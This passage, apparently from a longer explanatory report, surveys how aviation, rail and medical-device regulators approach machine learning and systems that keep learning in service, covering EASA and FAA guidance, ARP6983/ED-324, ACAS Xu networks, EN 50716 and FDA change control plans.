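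The best-documented case is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a calculation that needs a lot of computing with a compact neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins chose the function because its criticality was low (level D) and the pilot can ignore its suggestion. Collins described the network, its training data and its intended operating conditions, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out the method of compliance, and did not relax its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger system. Cofer, one of the three writers, works for Collins, so their verdict that the project shows novel algorithms "can be certified under existing processes" comes partly from the applicant. An approved issue paper is also only an agreement on what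 evidence will count, and it comes before approval of the equipment itself.

Because the network imitates a conventional calculation, engineers can check its output against the right answer for any input, which is a great advantage. The FAA wants to study three kinds of application, and the first is using a network like this one as an efficient substitute for equations that are too slow to solve in flight. The other two involve interpreting images and surroundings, where no formula gives the right answer.

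### Europe's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started earlier and took what Bezzecchi and colleagues call a "standards-first" approach, in contrast to the FAA's reliance on individual projects. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them under their oversight. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance. Its central concept is "learning assurance", planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process and that the model can handle inputs it has not previously received.

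The paper sets different limits for different kinds of training. For supervised learning, in which people supply the correct output for each training example, EASA will initially accept no trained item at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the examples carry no correct answers, it will initially accept only level D. It postponed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to a later issue of the paper. None of these terms implies that a system keeps learning in service, because developers can use any of the three methods in a laboratory and then freeze the result.

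EASA's position on learning in service follows from how it wants developers to work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its guidance keeps training offline and explicitly separate from running the model on the aircraft. The guidance focuses on a static model under configuration control, which means that every change is recorded and approved. Even a change of onboard computer requires an analysis of which evidence still holds. A network that updated its weights in flight would not fit this scheme, although EASA presents the scheme as a description of what it will accept for now and not as a prohibition.

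EASA began to turn the guidance into regulatory material on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains what EASA calls "detailed specifications" on the trustworthiness of AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems later. Learning in service is not among the current or planned topics the article lists.

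A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for particular fields. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations it may affect, including those for pilots, air traffic control, aerodromes and air taxis. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

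In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. These additions widen what developers may train and how much authority the trained system may have, but they do not imply that the system may keep learning in flight.

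The AI Act allows for the possibility that systems will keep learning after approval. The part of the Act to which NPA 2025-07 responds requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. European legislators thus regulated the practice in general and left its use in aircraft to aviation's own rules.

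### A standard still in draft

The clearest exclusion of learning in service comes from industry. SAE International, an engineering society that publishes standards, and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee first examined whether existing standards suited machine learning, the subject of SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and concluded that they were not sufficient by themselves. It has since been writing a new standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

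The committee described its seventh draft to an FAA meeting in August 2025. According to the slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version covers only "non-adaptive" models from supervised learning, up to level C. The committee's reason is that allowing only offline learning "limits risk by preventing online learning". The committee plans for a second version to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

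| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage under DO-178C | EASA Issue 2, supervised | EASA Issue 2, unsupervised | ARP6983 / ED-324, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition shown to matter by itself | Not at first | Not at first | Outside its scope |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision tested both ways | Not at first | Not at first | Outside its scope |
| C | Major | Every statement run | Possible | Not at first | Covered |
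| D | Minor | None | Possible | Possible | Covered, for supervised learning |

The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. At that time EUROCAE also expected a report on reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

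Publication would not settle everything, because the FAA objects to the draft standard's content. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on measuring the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid range, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. EASA is more concerned about timing, since it wants the standard ready to support its own rulemaking.

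For a frozen model, the dispute over whether to assess the development process or measure the finished model is one of emphasis, and a sensible regulator would want both kinds of evidence. Neither works for a model that keeps learning in service, because part of its development happens in the aircraft with no engineer present and there is never a finished model to measure.

### What regulators had approved by late 2026

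The European record consists largely of forecasts. EASA reports that it has applied its concept papers to real certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that an authority writes for one unusual design. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first to be a system that warns pilots they may run off the end of the runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based avionics, said in an interview with Vertical that he hoped to certify the first such equipment by the end of the year of the interview.

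None of this amounts to an approval. In September 2026, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI was "being explored" to assist aircrew, and the recent results it listed were guidance, a proposal and research, with no certified product. In the United States, the firmest public result is the method agreed for Collins's altitude adviser. The European and US results both concern frozen models, and none of them brings a continually learning controller closer to use in a civil aircraft.

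### Collision avoidance: rules, tables, networks

Aircraft collision avoidance has gone through most of the kinds of controller described so far. Since the early 1990s, airliners in the United States have carried TCAS, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. The main test divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to get the time left, then compares that time with a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. At 25,000 feet the threshold is 35 seconds, which two jets approaching head-on at a combined 960 knots reach when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart. Other rules deal with height, slow approaches and reversals of earlier advice. Engineers rewrote rules when accidents and incidents exposed weaknesses. Version 7.1, for example, changed the reversal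 logic and reworded an instruction that crews had misunderstood.

ACAS X, the successor, works from a table. Engineers specified how aircraft tend to move, partly from radar recordings, and how bad each outcome is. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach and found the cheapest advice for every situation:

cost(situation) = the lowest, over all possible advice, of [penalty for the advice + average cost of the situations that may follow]

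In an example with invented numbers, a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01, because needless alerts disturb crews and lead them to ignore later ones. If the risk of collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.005 without the alert and 0.011 with it, so the table entry is "no alert". If the risks are 3% and 0.2%, the expected penalties are 0.03 and 0.012, so the entry is "alert". Engineers did not choose these entries directly, but they chose everything used to compute them.

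The FAA describes ACAS X as using "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", but an engineer could fairly call it optimisation, since nobody fitted the table's entries to examples of correct advice. A rule against learned components would therefore exclude or allow the latest collision-avoidance standard depending on how the rule defined learning. Under either definition, people can inspect the table's entries. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved in which geometrical situations each kind of vertical advice is safe, and found entries in the table as it then stood that conflicted with those conditions. The table's developers could correct those entries before anyone flew with them.

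The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, and its table grew to more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics. In 2016 Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues showed that neural networks could imitate such a table in under three megabytes. The well-known research version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time left. As with Collins's altitude adviser, the right answers already existed, so developers could compare the networks with the table at every entry. They had no such reference between entries, where the networks may do something the table would not have done.

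These networks became the standard test for verification tools. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that several properties held for every input in a stated range, and found a counterexample to another. That property required the network to advise "weak left" or nothing when the other aircraft was far above or below and the last advice had been "weak left", but for some inputs it advised something else. The refutations in the 2026 competition likewise mean that a network broke a stated property somewhere in the range, not that two aircraft would collide.

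Studying collisions requires following the aircraft from one piece of advice to the next. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to each turn and an intruder that flies straight on, they found encounters that end in a collision. The networks imitate an early version of the tables, and the published standard for ACAS Xu uses tables, so the finding does not carry over to equipment in service. It does show how much a list of proved properties can leave out, even for very small networks that experts have studied for years.

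Criticality is another obstacle. The collision logic in TCAS has to meet level B, and a network doing the same job at that level would fall outside EASA's initial limits and the first version of ARP6983. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* lists collision avoidance and autonomous flight control as areas with great potential but continuing uncertainty about certification. Collision-avoidance logic has moved from rules to tables to experimental networks, but nobody proposed at any stage that the units should learn from their own encounters. If each unit did, two aircraft approaching each other might no longer share the same logic, and their safety depends on one climbing while the other descends.

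### A rule in practice, not in law

Neither American nor European airworthiness law bans learning in service. The regulations state what a system must achieve, so a manufacturer could in principle apply for approval of one that learns. However, an authority approves a design, each aircraft has to match it, and changes to it need approval. The regulations do not settle whether a network's weights are part of that design. If they are, every update in flight is an unapproved change. If the approved design is instead the learning method together with fixed limits on its effects, the weights are expected to vary, like the accumulated error in the tank controller. The second reading seems workable only where somebody can prove that the limits hold. The FAA's mention of recurrent certification suggests that it has not chosen between the two.

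In practice, aviation regulators firmly decline to approve systems that keep learning in service. The FAA has no method for assuring such systems, EASA's guidance assumes a static model, and the industry standard explicitly excludes adaptive ones. A manufacturer with a delivery date will treat this as a ban, but regulators can relax the practice one project at a time, starting with a small drone, without new legislation. Research on runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor can override a complex controller, may give them a reason to do so. At design assurance levels A and B, EASA's current position is also close to a ban on all learned components, though this too is a statement of what the agency will accept rather than a law.

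This practice leaves a gap, because the limits in the new guidance apply to machine learning and the MH-96 contained none. Engineers wrote every line of its logic, so a modern equivalent could go through DO-178C as ordinary software, as did the fixed software that contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its safety would depend on engineers analysing how its gain behaves when an aircraft is already out of control, and a rule about learning would not prompt them to do that analysis.

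## Why do rail standards advise against machine learning in safety software?

The most important safety function on a railway is interlocking, which stops anyone from giving two trains permission to use the same piece of track. Engineers can specify it almost completely. In the nineteenth century they built interlockings from metal bars that blocked one another's levers, and later engineers used relays and then software for much the same logic. Rail standards developed around functions like this one, which partly explains why they discourage trained models more than aviation standards do.

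### A junction with two routes

Suppose a line from the north and a line from the east merge into a single track that leads to a platform. They meet at a set of points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. Signal A protects the northern line and signal B the eastern one. Detectors sense whether a train is on the junction or at the platform. The whole safety logic fits in a small table.

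| Route | Points must be locked | Must be empty | Must not already be set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: north to platform | Straight | Junction and platform | Route B |
| B: east to platform | Turned | Junction and platform | Route A |

The first row, written as a rule, is:

A green = A requested AND B not set AND junction empty AND platform empty AND points straight

A signaller requests route A and, a minute later, route B. The interlocking refuses B because A is set. When the first train passes signal A, the signal returns to red, and the points stay locked until the train has cleared them. Even then, the interlocking allows B only once the train has left the platform.

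Engineers can check these rules exhaustively. The two rules depend on eight yes-or-no values: two route requests, whether each route is already set, two track detectors and two reports from the points. That makes 256 combinations, and exactly one of them turns both signals green. This happens when both requests arrive at the same instant, the track is empty, neither route is set yet, and a broken sensor reports the points as both straight and turned. Adding "AND points not turned" to the first rule prevents it. A real interlocking may have hundreds of routes, too many to check one combination at a time, but engineers can still prove mathematically that conflicting signals never turn green together, because every rule is a short logical formula.

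A network trained on this interlocking's decisions could at best reproduce the table. Adaptation also wouldn't help when equipment fails, because a train can usually stop. It might help an aircraft with a jammed tail surface, which has to keep flying. Railway engineers design track detectors to report "occupied" when they lose power, so a fault delays trains instead of endangering them.

A fault in interlocking logic could cause a collision, so interlocking has to meet the highest safety integrity level (SIL). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé et al., 2026) cites the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking is at SIL 4 and door control at SIL 3. These functions run continuously, so engineers express the level as dangerous failures per hour instead of the share of demands that fail. SIL 4 allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, an average of less than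 one every 11,000 years.

### From fault correction to all machine learning

Rail software standards are based on IEC 61508, the general standard that defines the integrity levels. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, adapted it for signalling software as EN 50128, which it replaced with EN 50716 in November 2023. All three standards contain tables that grade programming techniques for each integrity level.

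According to *AI at work* (2021), a study of technical standards, the entry on AI in the general standard, IEC 61508, concerns AI for correcting errors, and another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict, correct and control faults. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, are therefore too broad when they summarise the standard as neutral on AI at SIL 1 and "positively not recommended" above that. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that EN 50128 describes AI in similarly favourable terms but advises against such uses above SIL 0, then the lowest level. A German contents list from the publisher VDE Verlag gives the technique's English name as "AI Fault Correction".

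The older advice was therefore about programs that work out how to repair a fault in a running system, not trained models that read signals from camera images. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the full text of EN 50716, renames the entry "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and leaves a blank where the old description stood in the list of techniques.

| Standard | What the entry covers | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
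|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | AI for correcting faults | No such level | No view | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50128 | AI for correcting faults | Possible | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| EN 50716 (2023) | All AI and machine learning in the software architecture | No view | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

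The rail entry advises against all learned components, whether they are frozen or keep learning, while aviation's guidance accepts some frozen models at the lower levels. The same table also advises against "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a program rearranges itself while running, whether or not it was trained. The table has no entry for classical adaptive control.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. According to IEC (2026), voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the new scope deals with AI by "software technology class". A 2025 draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class I, which covers AI for which existing safety standards are enough. It applies the standard to class II, which covers AI that needs additional methods, only together with a separate specification on AI and functional safety. Class III covers AI for which no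 adequate methods are known. A developer would then have to ask whether known methods can show that a program is safe, which is a better question than whether the program counts as AI. The changes that IEC (2026) lists for the software part do not mention the fault-correction entry. EN 50716 is a separate standard, so its table will stay as it is until CENELEC amends it.

### What "not recommended" requires

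A developer may use a technique that EN 50716 does not recommend, but must record the reasons in the project's software quality assurance plan or a document that the plan cites. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor independent of the project team then judges the software. The standard lists approved combinations of techniques, which the assessor must accept as valid, checking only that the developers applied them correctly. If the developers justify some other combination, the assessor "may find this acceptable". Developers who choose a trained model may therefore finish the work before learning whether the assessor accepts their justification.

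The broader entry of 2023 formally changed little, because EN 50716 also requires developers to justify any technique that its tables do not list. A trained model would have needed a written justification even without the entry. But the entry shifts the presumption against the model, and some readers take it for a ban. *AI in Railway Software*, a guide from the software company Critical Software, says that the table "prohibits" machine learning in the architecture at any SIL.

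The standard gives the same advice against machine learning at all four levels, but its traceability requirement comes closer to a ban at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Traceability is mandatory at those levels, and according to the standard, machine learning does not break requirements down into traceable parts. Developers still have to meet this requirement even if they have a persuasive reason for using a network. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, traceability is only highly recommended, so developers can argue for an alternative.

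The rules on software maintenance would make it difficult for a controller to learn in service. Each change to the software needs a record that describes the change, analyses its effect on the whole system and reports new tests. If every weight update counted as a change, a controller that updated its weights once a minute would need 1,440 records a day.

European law gives manufacturers alternatives to following a standard such as EN 50716. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by the French rail safety authority EPSF, explains that manufacturers can show a risk is acceptable by following recognised standards, by comparing the system with a similar one already in service, or by estimating the risk explicitly. Explicit estimation suits new technology. Its usual target for a failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same as in civil aviation.

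### CENELEC's reasons

EN 50716 gives its reasons in an annex. Nobody can trace requirements to the parts of a trained network, and test coverage is hard to show. Both problems are familiar from aviation. The training data are also unlikely to represent every possible input.

The annex adds that machine learning is valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic cannot fully specify the requirements. Interlocking doesn't meet that condition, because a truth table specifies it completely. Where no such table exists, developers want a network because it will respond sensibly to inputs that nobody listed, but this also means they have no list to check whether it "has learned the correct function". The argument is strong, and it applies to models frozen before deployment as much as to those that keep learning.

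Another of the reasons is overstated. According to the annex, developers cannot supplement tests of a trained network with static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. The verification tools described earlier do exactly that for small networks. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, point to networks built so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output:

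change in output ≤ K × change in input

Suppose K is 2, so a network's score changes by at most twice the size of a disturbance to the image. If the score for "track clear" is 0.8 above the threshold, no disturbance smaller than 0.4 can reverse the answer. This helps with another of CENELEC's concerns, that tiny alterations to an image can change how a network classifies it, but not with incomplete training data, because an image of a trailer lying across the rails differs from one of an empty track by more than a small disturbance.

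In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) divide the problem much as the FAA does. They expect the software that runs a network to meet its safety integrity level (SIL) easily, and see the difficulty in the decisions the network produces. When they wrote, nobody had completed a safety case for AI that makes a safety decision alone, or obtained approval for one. They considered only frozen models, and judged the problem "far more complicated" for systems that keep learning.

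### The draft amendment of April 2026

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 that is meant to clear up misunderstandings and leaves every recommendation in place. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the proposal for the amendment, explains that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage, so CENELEC cannot yet refer to them or relax its advice.

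In the draft of CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, the table applies to the architecture of "run-time functions". It does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code or application data, such as the table of routes for a particular station. If a signalling company used a language model to draft the two rules for the junction, the advice against machine learning would not apply to those rules. They would still have to go through the ordinary process. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the existing standard makes functional testing of application data like these rules mandatory and highly recommends a formal proof that the data are correct. A proof would have caught the fault with the points sensor whether a person or a language model had written the rules.

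The draft also says that developers should consider keeping local copies of cloud-based models, which may later behave differently or disappear, and should record the versions of models and data. It repeats the reasons for caution about trained components almost unchanged, but drops a sentence from 2023 saying that only industries without rigorous software verification were integrating machine learning into their products.

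Comments on the draft closed on 26 June 2026. Its catalogue entry still lists it at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 25 April 2027, and its wording may change before then. ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), the Slovak edition of EN 50716, withdraws the older EN 50128 from 30 October 2026, but EN 50716 allows railways to keep reusing software developed under the older standard.

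### The French authority's conditions

In its note, EPSF asks what would have to be true before the authority could authorise a train that contains a trained model. The note is a non-binding discussion paper, and EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning. EPSF concentrates on models trained on labelled examples to perceive things such as signals, and leaves models that take the safety decision themselves for later study.

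EPSF does not authorise components separately, so a manufacturer would submit the whole vehicle and show how the model contributes to its safety. The note sets four requirements:

- Developers must demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use, which might limit speed, darkness or fog.
- Someone must monitor whether the accuracy lasts, because sensors age and new types of signal appear beside the track.
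- After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did.
- The people who use the model or investigate its failures must have the skills and tools to question its outputs.

The third requirement leads EPSF to rule out learning in service, for a reason that aviation's guidance stresses less. French railway companies report more than 20,000 safety events a year, and the authority relies on finding their causes. Investigators can replay an event only if they have the recorded inputs and the model as it was at the time. EPSF concludes that "at this stage" developers must freeze learning before the model enters service, but the same note later leaves open whether freezing is necessary and sufficient. Freezing is not strictly necessary for replay, because a learning model could store a copy of its weights before every update. Nor is it sufficient, because investigators could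 not replay an event if nobody had recorded the camera images. Even with stored copies, though, developers would still have to demonstrate the accuracy of each new version.

A frozen model performs worse after the railway installs new signals, until its developers retrain it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that retraining also means revising the documented operating conditions, which is slow and expensive.

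### Obstacles on the track

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s without trained models. According to *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, they rely on special equipment on both the train and the track. Barriers, platform doors and intruder detectors also keep people off the rails. The new aim is to run driverless trains on ordinary lines without modifying the lines, so the train must recognise signals and obstacles itself. Drivers on these lines watch for trespassers, animals, fires, floods and stuck road vehicles, and the British manual of rules for drivers is 948 pages long. Nobody can write a truth table for recognising a cow in fog from a camera image.

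EPSF describes a hypothetical design. A camera films the track ahead, and a trained model assigns what it sees to one of six categories.

| Model's output | Train's response |
|---|---|
| No obstacle | Carry on |
| Human, animal, tree or rock | Emergency braking |
| Smoke | Accelerate to the permitted maximum, so as not to stop beside a fire |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this model's safety. Suppose one version labels 5% of people as animals and overlooks one person in 100,000, while another never confuses people with animals but overlooks one in 100. The second version is more accurate on people overall, but a train using it would be a thousand times more likely to run someone over. Labelling a person as smoke would be even worse than overlooking them, because the train would speed up.

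The share of obstacles that a detector may overlook depends on how often trains meet them. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours, then:

dangerous misses per hour = 0.001 × share of obstacles missed

The last column below uses the earlier formula for failure-free tests, counting encounters with obstacles instead of hours.

| Share missed | Dangerous misses per hour | Matching SIL | Encounters needed without a miss |
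|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | None | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 | 3 million |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the target accuracy of AI models is typically 80% to 99%. If 99% means that the detector overlooks one obstacle in 100, it fails to reach even SIL 1 on these assumptions. The camera takes many pictures as the train approaches, but a model that misses a person in fog in one picture is likely to miss the same person in the others. If its errors were independent, a model that missed 20% of single pictures would miss an obstacle in all of ten pictures only once in ten million encounters. Collecting 30,000 real encounters would take 30 million hours of running, so developers would have to stage or simulate most of them and show that the substitutes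 were realistic. A simple checker behind the model would not remove the problem, because the checker would also need a way to detect the obstacle.

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul, the best-documented driverless project on an open line, took another approach. It runs iron-ore trains with nobody on board through a remote part of Western Australia. Crewed trains typically stopped three times a journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour. Erskine and Milburn report that the project had not resolved every problem of watching the track ahead, yet Australia's rail safety regulator accepted its safety case. The line's remoteness presumably removed much of the risk that a better detector would have to address near a city.

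Passenger railways have adopted AI more slowly than they hoped. In 2019 the French operator SNCF was developing a passenger train with an AI module that would react to hazards on the line, and aimed to run fully autonomous trains by 2025. In September 2026 Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote that railways still used AI only in functions not critical to safety, and not, for example, in obstacle detection.

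Keeping a driver on board makes approval easier. Braband and Schäbe say that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. EPSF is more cautious because a person cannot question a warning that never appears. This risk grows if drivers come to rely on the warnings and watch the track less closely.

The table's targets may be stricter than the law requires. EPSF notes that European rules accept a less demanding target if the applicant shows that safety will not fall below its current level. For obstacle detection, this would mean comparing the model with a driver, and Erskine and Milburn observe that a driver often sees a hazard too late to avoid it. A detector that did slightly better might therefore qualify while falling well short of SIL 4. But the comparison needs good figures on what drivers miss, and there is no record when a driver passes a trespasser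 without noticing. Erskine and Milburn also cite research on self-driving cars suggesting that the public may expect a machine to be about 100 times as safe as an average driver.

The requirement to give reasons therefore affects interlockings and obstacle detectors differently. The developer of an interlocking would struggle to name any benefit of a trained model that could outweigh the loss of a complete proof. The developer of an obstacle detector can quote CENELEC's statement about where machine learning is valuable, but still lacks the evidence to satisfy an assessor. A ban would make that evidence useless even if someone collected it, and trains on open suburban lines would still depend on a driver's eyesight.

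## Why do medical-device rules leave room for devices that change?

Many medical devices have no safe state like that of a railway, where the signals turn red and the trains wait when equipment fails. A person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, can die from too much of the drug or from too little, so an insulin pump that switches itself off replaces one danger with another. The right dose also differs between people, and from week to week in the same person. American law now lets the FDA approve a device's future changes along with the device, and pumps that adjust their own dosing are already on sale.

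### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different output after an update. The FDA's examples of locked algorithms include static look-up tables and complex classifiers, so the term covers both fixed controllers and frozen models.

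These definitions are better suited to a program that reads X-rays than to one that controls a pump. An insulin controller's response to a glucose reading depends on its record of recent doses, much as the water tank controller's response depends on accumulated error. Taken literally, the FDA's definition would make the insulin controller adaptive unless that record counts as part of the input.

In 2019 the AI devices on the American market were typically locked, meaning they did not learn during use, and a manufacturer that retrained one would probably have needed a new FDA review. That arrangement doesn't work for a device that keeps learning. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that the algorithm could drift away from the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA therefore suggested that manufacturers describe in advance a "region of potential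 changes" around the original device and a method for keeping the device safe within that region. The agency had already accepted similar plans for a few genetic sequencing tests, but warned that it might need new legal powers to go further.

Congress granted those powers in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) which the FDA has approved or cleared. The section also covers devices without AI. The FDA published its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write that the reissued guidance covers what a plan must include and which changes still need a new application.

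The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to follow a three-part plan to retrain the model on more data and reduce false alarms.

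1. The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or people will install them, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, keep test data away from training, retrain the model, test it against a pass mark and tell users about the result.
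3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined. Here the main risk is that a model which raises fewer false alarms will also miss more emergencies.

The FDA leaves the pass mark in this example as letters, so the numbers below are invented. The original model catches 90% of emergencies, a share known as its sensitivity. The plan allows an update to lose at most 3 percentage points, which puts the limit at 87%, and requires false alarms to fall. The manufacturer tests each update on 1,000 recorded emergencies. Since another 1,000 might give a slightly different result, the plan applies the limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, where s is the measured sensitivity and n the number of emergencies:

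lower end = s − 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

| Version | Emergencies caught | Lower end | False alarms per patient per day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 of 1,000 | Not needed | 6 | Approved with the plan |
| Update A | 895 of 1,000 | 87.6% | 5 | Manufacturer may release it |
| Update B | 880 of 1,000 | 86.0% | 3 | Manufacturer may not release it |

Update B halves the false alarms, and its measured sensitivity of 88% is above the limit. But it still fails because the test can't rule out a true sensitivity of 86%. The FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and leave the old version in place. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Some doctors might prefer Update B, since staff who hear constant false alarms stop responding to them, but the manufacturer would have to make that case in a new application.

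A third update might keep the sensitivity and also warn of instability 15 minutes before it starts. In 2019, the FDA considered this case and concluded that the agency might need to review the change first, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Even an improvement falls outside a plan that doesn't list it.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to test each update against both the original device and the latest version. This closes the loophole described earlier for daily updates. Without the comparison with the original, ten updates that each lost half a percentage point would all pass, and the alarm would then catch only 85% of emergencies, below the 87% limit.

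Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, received an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained model had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked model, and its plan made retraining easier without letting the software learn in use.

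### Automatic updates

The guidance also covers updates that software makes without human review, which the FDA equates with "continuous learning". The FDA promises only to consider plans for such updates, weighing the device's benefits and risks. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic changes and recommends that they consult the agency first. Even so, a manufacturer of a learning device has a defined way to ask for approval, which the FAA does not yet offer.

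Medical regulators in other countries are moving in the same direction. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of national regulators, allows for automatic updates and for versions that differ between hospitals or patients. The forum wants pass marks to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The document creates no legal requirements, and some countries may not accept such plans.

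Frequent automatic updates make the pass mark less reliable. If an update's true sensitivity is exactly 87%, the test above will wrongly pass it about 2.5% of the time. If the software produces a new update of that quality every day and tests it on fresh data, the chance that at least one slips through within 40 days is:

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%

A plan for daily learning would therefore need a stricter pass mark or fewer attempts. It would also need correct labels every day, which means someone has to decide which recorded episodes were real emergencies. No hospital will have a thousand new ones within a day.

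This may be one reason few manufacturers seem to have tried. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (about one in six) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The number that learn in service is unknown, because the FDA's public list of AI devices does not record it. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Most radiology tools that the FDA has cleared are locked, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, so devices that keep learning must be a minority, and probably a very small one.

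The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI, which includes language models. It issued a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI by autumn 2027, and to finalise separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

### How an insulin pump adapts

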